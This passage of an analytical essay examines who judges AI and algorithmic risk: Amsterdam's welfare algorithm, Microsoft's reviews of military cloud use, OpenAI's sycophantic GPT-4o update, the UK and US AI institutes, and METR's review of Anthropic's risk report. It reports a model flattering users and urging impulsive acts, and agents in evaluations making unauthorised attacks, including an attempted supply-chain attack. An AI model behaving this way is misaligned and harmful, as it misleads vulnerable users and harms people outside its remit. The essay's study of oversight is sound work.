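The tool seems fair in one respect, since a blameless applicant has the same 10% chance of being investigated in either group. But it flags a larger share of group A, and its flags are much less reliable for group B. Suppose the developers improved it for group B so that it still made 80 correct flags but only 40 wrong ones. Flags would then be 67% reliable for both groups, but a blameless applicant's chance of being flagged would be 10% in group A and only 4.4% in group B.

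The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group's applications that contain errors. Let *t* be the share of those applications that the tool flags, and *f* the share of error-free applications that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

*tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a tool flags the same share of applications with errors in two groups, and the same share of error-free ones. If errors are more common in one group, the share of flagged applications that actually contain errors must differ between the groups, unless the tool never flags an error-free application. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. Better engineering can reduce all of the tool's mistakes, but as long as it makes some and the base rates differ, someone has to choose which inequality to tolerate.

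That choice depends on how a flag affects people. If an investigation is humiliating or delays someone's rent money, the city might care most about giving blameless people in each group the same chance of avoiding one. If investigators treat a flag as strong evidence of fraud, the city might care more about making flags equally reliable across groups. Auditors who report only one measure make this choice for the reader. New York at least makes the choice publicly, in its rule for auditors, but *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors are often unsure which measure suits the context.

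The base rates may be unreliable. If officials investigated group A more thoroughly in the past, they will have found more of its errors, and the 20% and 10% in the table will partly reflect how closely they looked at each group. A technical reviewer can warn about this but often cannot correct it, because nobody knows what officials would have found in the applications they did not investigate.

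### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to build a fair tool of this kind, an algorithm called Smart Check that would help decide which welfare applications to send to the city's investigators. *MIT Technology Review*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on the attempt in June 2025. Officials hoped the algorithm would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations and be less biased than human caseworkers. They had reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm.

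The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect. They gave it 15 characteristics of each applicant and left out nationality, sex and age. In tests on past cases, it still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The team reweighted the training cases, which reduced the disparity, and the city approved a pilot with real applications in 2023.

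The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project. Its members distrusted the idea of using an algorithm to look for wrongdoing among people already in a precarious position. Making the error rates more even would not have addressed that objection. The city heard the objection but went ahead with the pilot.

In the pilot, Smart Check was biased again, but in a different direction. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at identifying the applications that needed investigation. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November.

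The split seems largely to have worked here. The technical reviewers measured the right things, tested the tool under real conditions and reported a disappointing result. An elected politician then acted on that result, although the city had invested years of work and a good deal of its reputation. A single team responsible for both the measurements and the decision might have found the tool harder to give up.

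The city knew of the council's objection and ran the pilot anyway, so this was overruled advice rather than an unasked question. The city stopped because Smart Check failed the city's own tests. If the tool had flagged fewer people, more accurately and without measurable bias, the city would probably have expanded it, and the council would have had no new argument to offer. The experiment that proved the tool inadequate also involved real applicants. Technical staff would not have helped the council prevent this, because it lacked the authority to refuse the pilot.

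### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In Amsterdam, the people running the tests could see what the system did. Microsoft had much less information when it reviewed how the Israeli military used its services.

Employees and journalists had raised concerns that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform and AI services in the war in Gaza. In May 2025, Microsoft announced the results of an internal review and of further fact-finding by an outside firm it did not name. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents to determine whether Israel's Ministry of Defence had complied with Microsoft's terms of service and AI code of conduct. The code requires customers to use human oversight and access controls, and bars them from using the services to cause harm in ways the law prohibits.

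Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken these rules, or that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. But it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds, which made the finding much weaker than it might have sounded.

In August the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited such use and opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including details of the Israeli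 defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some services for a unit within the ministry.

In the second review, the reviewers did not read the customer's data, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain. Some of the relevant records presumably existed in May, but a reviewer who knows which unit, country and kind of data to look for has a far better chance of finding them.

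The first review missed this because the reviewers had too little information, not because technical and normative review were split. Microsoft already had a rule against mass surveillance of civilians, and it acted on that rule once it had evidence. Adding an ethics board to the first review would have helped only if the board had thought to ask what the ministry was storing in such large quantities.

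A review of compliance with the terms did not address whether Microsoft should supply an army at war with services whose use it has promised not to inspect. Reviewers can find no breach year after year without anyone considering this question. The promise of privacy is also valuable, since a hospital or a newspaper would not want its cloud provider searching its files for misconduct. How far to trust a customer is therefore a normative question that an audit under the existing terms cannot settle.

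### What auditors of frontier developers would ask

Proposals for auditing frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, differ widely in what auditors would check. In the narrowest proposals, auditors check whether a company has kept its promises. A company that promises little can do well in such an audit, much as a New York employer can comply with the law despite an impact ratio of 0.33.

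Checking compliance with a rule can still require a normative judgement if the rule itself contains one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to assess their compliance with its safety provisions. One provision would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. An auditor could hardly have checked this without judging which risks are reasonable. The governor vetoed the bill. Its narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and relies mainly on disclosure. Developers have to publish a safety framework and describe how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they do not have to commission an annual audit.

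The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, keeps the two questions further apart. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and explain them. In many cases they must also have independent evaluators test their models. The developer then compares the evaluators' evidence about what a model can do with the criteria it chose. The EU's AI Office at least has the authority to question why the developer set its thresholds where it did.

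Brundage and colleagues propose a much wider remit for auditors, who could define some of their own criteria. The auditors would verify companies' safety and security claims and compare the companies' practices with outside standards. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI, so an auditor could have asked whether the chatbot for teenagers encouraged unhealthy attachment. Parts of this idea are already in use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviews some developers' reports on the risks of their systems.

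The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they can justify, from limited checks that rely heavily on what the company provides to continuous verification designed to detect deception. Grades would make a finding like Microsoft's in May 2025 harder to misread, because "no evidence of a breach" means little from a reviewer with access only to interviews and selected documents, and much more from one who could inspect the systems. But the grade reflects only the strength of the evidence, so a company could earn a high one for an audit with strong evidence that it meets a lax standard.

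Hadfield and Clark proposed another arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it required, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to ensure that companies achieved them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. This keeps the central value judgement with an elected government and leaves the methods to specialists. But regulators might compete for customers by being lenient. The government would also have to check the regulators' work, and New York's experience suggests that this needs more expertise than a city consumer department had in 2023.

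## What happens when testers find a problem that no release test covers?

Outside auditors often miss problems because they cannot get the information they need, but a company's own testers can at least use the product before release. In April 2025, some expert testers at OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for the problem and launched the update anyway.

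### OpenAI's flattering update

The update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

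The problem came from the model's training. OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

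The finished model then went through several forms of review.

| Form of review | What it examined | Role in the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of tasks, including maths, coding and chat | Evidence of usefulness |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to talk to | Opinion, with no power to block |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Could block a launch |
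| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe dangers such as bioweapons, known harms and possible new ones | Part of the safety evaluations, for some launches only |
| A/B tests | How a small group of users reacted to the new version | Evidence of what users liked |

None of the tests that could block a launch covered sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly dealt with attempts to misuse the model, and a user who enjoys its flattery is not misusing it. OpenAI also measured whether its models deceived people or made things up, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

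OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance. But the company had no launch test for either problem and had not told its expert testers to look for them. Some of the testers were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style.

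OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' unease was enough reason to hold back an update that had done well in offline evaluations and A/B tests. It launched the update, mainly because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked because OpenAI judged them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used in training. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in a test that measured approval. The ratings also came too early to capture most of the harm, because someone may be delighted when a chatbot praises their plan to quit their job and regret quitting a month later.

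OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### A lost finding or overruled advice?

The launch decision itself was overruled advice. The people who made it knew that some experts had doubts, considered waiting and went ahead.

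But the advice was vague. "Slightly off" is a much weaker warning than "this model will encourage a distressed person to do something reckless". If OpenAI had asked its testers to look for sycophancy, they might have come back with transcripts that were hard to ignore. In that respect, the problem looks like a failure to ask the right question. The research on emotional reliance looks more like a lost finding, because OpenAI had relevant knowledge that it didn't use in the launch process, although nothing suggests that the researchers had examined this update.

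The split between technical and normative review explains only a little of this. OpenAI had already answered the normative question by discouraging sycophancy in the Model Spec. The expert testers also did both kinds of review, observing how the model behaved and judging whether its replies were respectful and in line with the company's values. They were the ones who noticed something, but they had no power to stop the launch.

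The more damaging division was between numerical evidence and impressions, and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers. That weighting involved a hidden value judgement, because treating users' approval as success assumes that what people like is good for them.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call", but it reached that view after the complaints. The testers' unease looks more significant now than it could have before the launch, particularly if they were often uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers say something feels off before 90% of harmful updates and 50% of harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag nine harmful ones and 45 harmless ones, so a flag would raise the probability of harm only from 10% to about 17%.

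Even so, a 17% risk might have been enough to justify waiting. Under Jeffrey's rule, a company facing that risk should withhold the update if wrongly releasing it would be more than about five times as bad as wrongly withholding it. Withholding it would have done OpenAI's users fairly little harm, since they already had a working version, while releasing it exposed hundreds of millions of people to a model that might give them bad advice about their lives.

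OpenAI promised to start treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when the A/B tests looked good. It was also adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and planned an early trial for volunteers.

The company made these promises a week after the launch, so the post-mortem can't show whether it kept them. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company now tests for sycophancy if it publishes the scores, but it is much harder to check whether it keeps the promise to act on qualitative concerns. When a launch goes ahead, nobody outside can tell whether the testers were satisfied or their managers overruled them, and companies have little reason to announce the launches they cancel. The best evidence would be a dated record of the testers' concerns and what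 the company did about each one.

### How red teams get their instructions

Red teams are supposed to find problems that fixed tests miss. OpenAI uses them partly to uncover new risks, but only for frontier models or products that introduce risky new features. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it may not have qualified for red teaming.

The organisation that commissions a red team usually decides which harms it looks for. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes three common groups of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of practice, covers much the same risks. These priorities are sensible, since a biological weapon made with a model's help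 could kill a great many people. But a biologist told to ask about pathogens is unlikely to find other kinds of problem, such as the model flattering lonely teenagers.

Red teams' instructions also vary in how open-ended they are. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in October 2024, describes two approaches. In scenario-based probing, experts check whether a model will help with defined steps in a particular plan, such as a crime. In goal-based probing, they start with a broad aim, such as "make a lot of money", and explore how far the model can get towards it.

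A scenario for testing the teen chatbot might be a 15-year-old trying to buy drugs, and a goal might be "keep a lonely user talking all night". The goal would be far more likely to reveal the attachment problem, but someone would first have to think of it.

Expert time limits what either approach can find. The AI Security Institute said that red teaming often covers fewer subjects than automated tests, and that testers usually try each scenario only once. If a chatbot behaves badly in one conversation out of five, a single trial will miss the problem 80% of the time. Ten independent trials would miss it about 11% of the time but take ten times as long.

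The institute was also piloting a system in which the results of quick automated tests determine whether a model needs closer attention. A worrying or surprising result leads to one or two weeks of more manual work, which may include some red teaming. Full expert red teaming, which can take several weeks, comes only after a large jump in capabilities or a further cause for concern. This reserves experts for the models that seem most dangerous, but a problem the automated tests do not measure may never reach the people best able to notice it. The institute recognised this danger and said that how well the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones was an open question.

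Red teamers rarely decide whether to release a model. Outside testers normally report to the developer, which may fix the problem, accept the risk or delay the launch. The developer often chooses those testers too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on outside assessors the companies select. "Entirely" is a little strong, because governments also test models, but companies can usually decide whether to let them.

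Red teams can still make a product safer without being able to block it. According to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's red teamers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement. The figure does not show how much of the improvement came from red teamers' reports, but developers can clearly do more with a working attack than with a remark that something feels off.

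The institute has since made an unexpected finding of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, it disclosed the incident and later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers that the target relies on. In September it published a new evaluation of the same kind of behaviour, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. The institute could publish the unexpected finding and write a test for it without first persuading a product manager to delay a launch.

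### What the UK institute says its job is

The UK government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In its first account of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it was not a regulator, did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. It described its work as a secondary check and a supplementary layer of oversight. In *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, a summary for the trade association techUK, Buckley (2024) wrote that the institute did not intend its evaluations to act as "stamps".

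The institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that companies could not prepare for its tests. In May 2024, it also declined to publicly name the companies whose models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Readers of the results could learn what AI could do in general, but not which products were a concern.

The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its work is still fairly broad, although the new name suggests a narrower interest in attacks and national security. The original plan covered misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. In 2026 the institute published studies of cyberattacks, biological tools and how AI influences people. An April study found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is. The institute therefore studies the problem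 that OpenAI missed, but publishing research does not stop a company from launching a model.

The AI Security Institute's description of its authority has hardly changed. The page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors de Zoete and Burnikell, calls it a research organisation within a government department. The institute says it studies what advanced AI can do, develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, and tries to influence developers and policy. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, was not meant to make policy recommendations.

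The institute has become more willing to comment on what developers should do. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thought they most urgently needed. It has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A minister could reasonably take that warning as a reason for caution, but the institute has no power to impose caution itself.

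In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's. The committee praised the institute's work, but thought that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks are acceptable, rather than the institute's scientists. It found that Britain had neither defined acceptable risks nor given anyone adequate powers to halt a release.

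### The US centre moves closer to the White House

The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the White House's influence over the centre was growing. Two anonymous former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The previous month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

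Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others argue that closer contact with the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is now $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, and it has no permanent director.

The Red Book committee wanted assessors and decision-makers to stay in contact, but it also wanted written assessments and independent review, which make it harder for officials to change a finding quietly.

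The centre still publishes some material, but it has reportedly stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems performed. On 24 November its parent institute, NIST, used *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to invite comments on a draft guide from the centre. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. A guide to good testing is useful, but it does not report how any particular model performed.

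Taylor (2026), who set up the centre under its earlier name, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the benchmarks governments use to check AI should be public and easy to interpret. There are decent reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a bioweapon could help someone build one. Those reasons seem much weaker for a summary of which risks the centre tested and whether it found a serious problem.

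An unpublished result may still reach the right people if the White House reads it and can act on it. But in September President Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Without publication, customers and legislators could not tell whether a company had ignored a warning.

### The case for restraint

One good reason for government testers not to approve or reject models is that doing so could reduce their access to them. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain that the UK institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. Companies are more likely to show an unreleased model to a partner that helps fix it than to an official who might ban it. Under this arrangement, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities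 through tests before release.

Restraint has not made that access secure, however. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute lost access for 17 days. Tact towards the companies could not have prevented this, because the decision came from the US government. A legal right to test models would protect the institute's access better, although British law might be hard to enforce against companies based abroad.

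Credibility is another reason. An agency that has approved a model has an interest in playing down problems that emerge later, because they make its approval look careless. An agency that only publishes measurements can report bad news without admitting a mistake. There is also less reason to pressure its staff if they cannot stop a launch worth billions of dollars.

The institute says it does not certify models because the science is too immature. Its testers cannot be confident that they have found everything a model can do, and they examine only some of the ways it might cause harm. If they called GPT-4o safe after testing it for hacking and bioweapons, many people would assume they had also checked whether it gave good advice to someone in distress.

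No list of tests can prove that a general-purpose model is safe, but one well-documented danger may be enough to show that it should not go on sale. A government could therefore block the most dangerous models without certifying any model as safe. The testers would not have to make that decision, because they could report the danger to a minister or regulator with the power to act on it. In Britain, however, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

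## Who decides that the risk in an AI safety case is acceptable?

Developers often use a safety case or a similar document to defend the decision to release a model. The top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is too broad to test directly, so they divide it into narrower claims that evidence can support. For the chatbot for teenagers, they might use test results to show that filters stop nearly all harmful replies, and a trial run of the monitoring system to show that staff catch the rest within a day. They also have to explain why these claims together show that the chatbot is acceptably safe, since neither would help much if the main danger were teenagers becoming emotionally attached to it.

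"Acceptably safe" combines a fact with a value judgement. Suppose the company shows that the chatbot will seriously harm no more than one in 100,000 users each year. With two million users, up to 20 teenagers would be seriously harmed each year. More testing might show that the true number is closer to 5 or to 50, but no test can show whether 20 is acceptable. That depends on how much the chatbot helps everyone else, what parents have agreed to and what a safer version would cost.

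A safety case can fail because it doesn't establish how large the risk is, as with the Nimrod, or because the risk is too high. Aviation regulators give manufacturers numerical limits for dangerous failures, such as the one in ten million that Boeing used for MCAS. Frontier AI developers mostly set their own limits, usually in words rather than numbers.

### Company frameworks and the law

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, describes four dangerous capabilities. A model might help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, or replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. It might be able to sabotage an organisation that relies on it, or automate research fast enough to upset the global balance of power.

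These are capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. An acceptance threshold, by contrast, sets how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place. For that, the policy uses phrases such as "a strong argument" that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, without putting a number on "significantly".

Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a risk report on its models. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Colleagues, and usually outside experts, comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. After deciding, they share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,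 a body of outside trustees that elects most of the board.

The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves if the company relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, namely that a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors' models would pose the same danger anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the same requirement in the version of the policy that took effect in February 2026.

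That version also changed what counts as acceptable. Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now makes recommendations for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a staff member who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.

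Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two people also judge models against the policy's thresholds, so they help set the thresholds they apply. The policy provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the company could pass that review with almost any threshold.

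OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep the decision inside the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a "critical capability level". An internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate. Each company wrote its own capability thresholds.

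The law mostly leaves these choices with developers. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer may go ahead only if it judges that its model meets its own risk criteria. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office but does not need the office's approval before release.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no probability of such an incident at which a developer must hold back a model.

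### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, appeared in February and concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. In the section on automated research, Anthropic is concerned that AI able to do the work of large research teams could rapidly advance weapons or AI itself, and so give enormous power to a small group of people or to the AI systems. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe from its current models as very low.

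The section is built like a safety case. Its top claim is that the risk is very low, and its main argument is that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to fully automate research in the fields that matter. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for the other fields because it understood that field best.

Anthropic's tests no longer gave much support to this argument. On one internal set of AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. The designer of another set had decided that a score below 0.6 would let Anthropic rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its policy's change log that confidently ruling out this level of ability was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

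Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether, within three months, better tools and supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five people initially chose something else. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

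Asking staff was reasonable. They used the model every day and named specific weaknesses that a benchmark might miss, such as its inability to manage an ambiguous, week-long task. A score of 0.613 on a set of short exercises does not prove that a model can do a researcher's job. But the model had exceeded a numerical limit that Anthropic itself had set, and the staff opinions that replaced that limit were much softer evidence.

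### METR's verdict

Anthropic asked METR to review a section of its Risk Report. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's conclusion was right but that the evidence was inadequate to establish it.

METR mainly objected that the survey's lowest answer covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. If every participant had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior colleague, the survey would have produced the same reassuring result. That would not imply a 40% risk of catastrophe, because replacing a junior colleague is not itself a catastrophe. But a survey that cannot distinguish 40% from 1% is poor support for calling the risk "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting participants write in any percentage.

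Another weakness was that Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had misread the question and given an answer that implied less risk was not prompted to correct it. METR saw summaries of the exchanges and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. It also pointed out that Anthropic had told staff, in the survey's title and introduction, that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and had referred in the crucial table to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

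One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. To be accurate, Anthropic would have had to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. Even if those 15 had been a random sample of staff, which they were not, their agreement would have been compatible with about 18% of staff disagreeing.

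METR also doubted that people could answer such questions accurately. In its earlier randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

The review divided Anthropic's case into five claims and rated each one on how rigorous the analysis was, how adequate the information was and how far METR agreed. These ratings are from the updated version, which assumed Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer.

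| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| It would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |
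| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI could be dangerous without fully automating research. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic's own policy treats dramatic acceleration as a danger alongside full automation. Anthropic's report tracked how quickly the company's models were improving and found steady progress, but with low confidence.

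METR agreed with the overall conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. METR said that without this evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the problems critical. In March, METR (2026) had also agreed with a separate report that the risk of sabotage by the same model was very low but not negligible, and said that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident.

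Months of uneventful use are good evidence about a model, but a company cannot have that evidence when it decides whether to release the model. Anthropic's executives had other information and later shared some of it with METR, which found it helpful but insufficient without outside evidence. The public model turned out not to do what Anthropic feared, but this does not show that the evidence was strong enough to justify Anthropic's confidence in February.

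The review also came too late to affect the release. METR began work on 6 March and sent Anthropic the two versions of its review on 27 April. By the time METR published them, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the risk report nor the review applied to it.

### The power to stop publication

Anthropic had a general veto over publication of METR's review because the two organisations were still testing the process. Their nondisclosure agreement also let Anthropic remove sensitive information. METR published the review without redactions and said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

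A veto can distort the public record even if a company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid provoking one. The agreement reduced this danger by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR also published both its original review and a version that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see which criticisms the company answered by changing its text. The published criticism is severe enough to suggest that the veto had little effect here, though a veto might deter a reviewer that depended on Anthropic for money.

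### What METR was asked to judge

METR rated whether Anthropic had described the risk correctly. Nothing in the review indicates that Anthropic asked METR whether the risk was worth taking.

Anthropic gave its own answer to that question elsewhere in the February report. It said that its continued development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as offering non-profit organisations discounts of 70–75%, doing safety research that others could use and advising policymakers. The conclusion is two sentences long and does not compare an estimate of the benefits with an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic said that its discussion of benefits would matter more if the risks rose.

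The comparison would be difficult because Anthropic put no number on "very low". If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, a probability of one in a million would mean 100 expected deaths, while one in a thousand would mean 100,000. Many people would call either probability very low, but they might accept only the first in return for cheaper software and better medical research. A board that has only the words cannot apply Jeffrey's rule for release decisions, which requires a numerical probability.

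METR did not examine this judgement because it reviewed the section on automated research, and the cost-benefit conclusion was in the report's closing section. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, outside reviewers are asked whether they disagree with any of a risk report's key claims, and they may publish any concerns as long as they protect confidential information. A reviewer of a whole report could therefore argue that the benefits did not justify the risks, although reviewers are not specifically asked for an opinion on this.

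Anthropic had already asked METR to make one value judgement. It removed some text from an earlier pilot report on sabotage (Anthropic, 2025) because the text was commercially sensitive or might help people misuse AI, and it asked METR to comment on whether this was appropriate. One of the four criteria in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency, and METR thought they did.

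This was normative review by a technical organisation, and METR could do it because it had read both the full text and the public version. METR's remit was narrower in May 2026. The section on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied substantially on material the public could not see, including the full survey and the internal tests. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

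Judging a redaction is much easier than judging a catastrophic risk. A reviewer can read a deleted paragraph and consider what a competitor would gain from it. A reviewer deciding whether Anthropic's work is worth its risks would need a view on the value of new medicines, the behaviour of rival companies and the rights of people who never agreed to the risk. METR's experience testing AI models gives it no special authority on these subjects.

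### What changed by August

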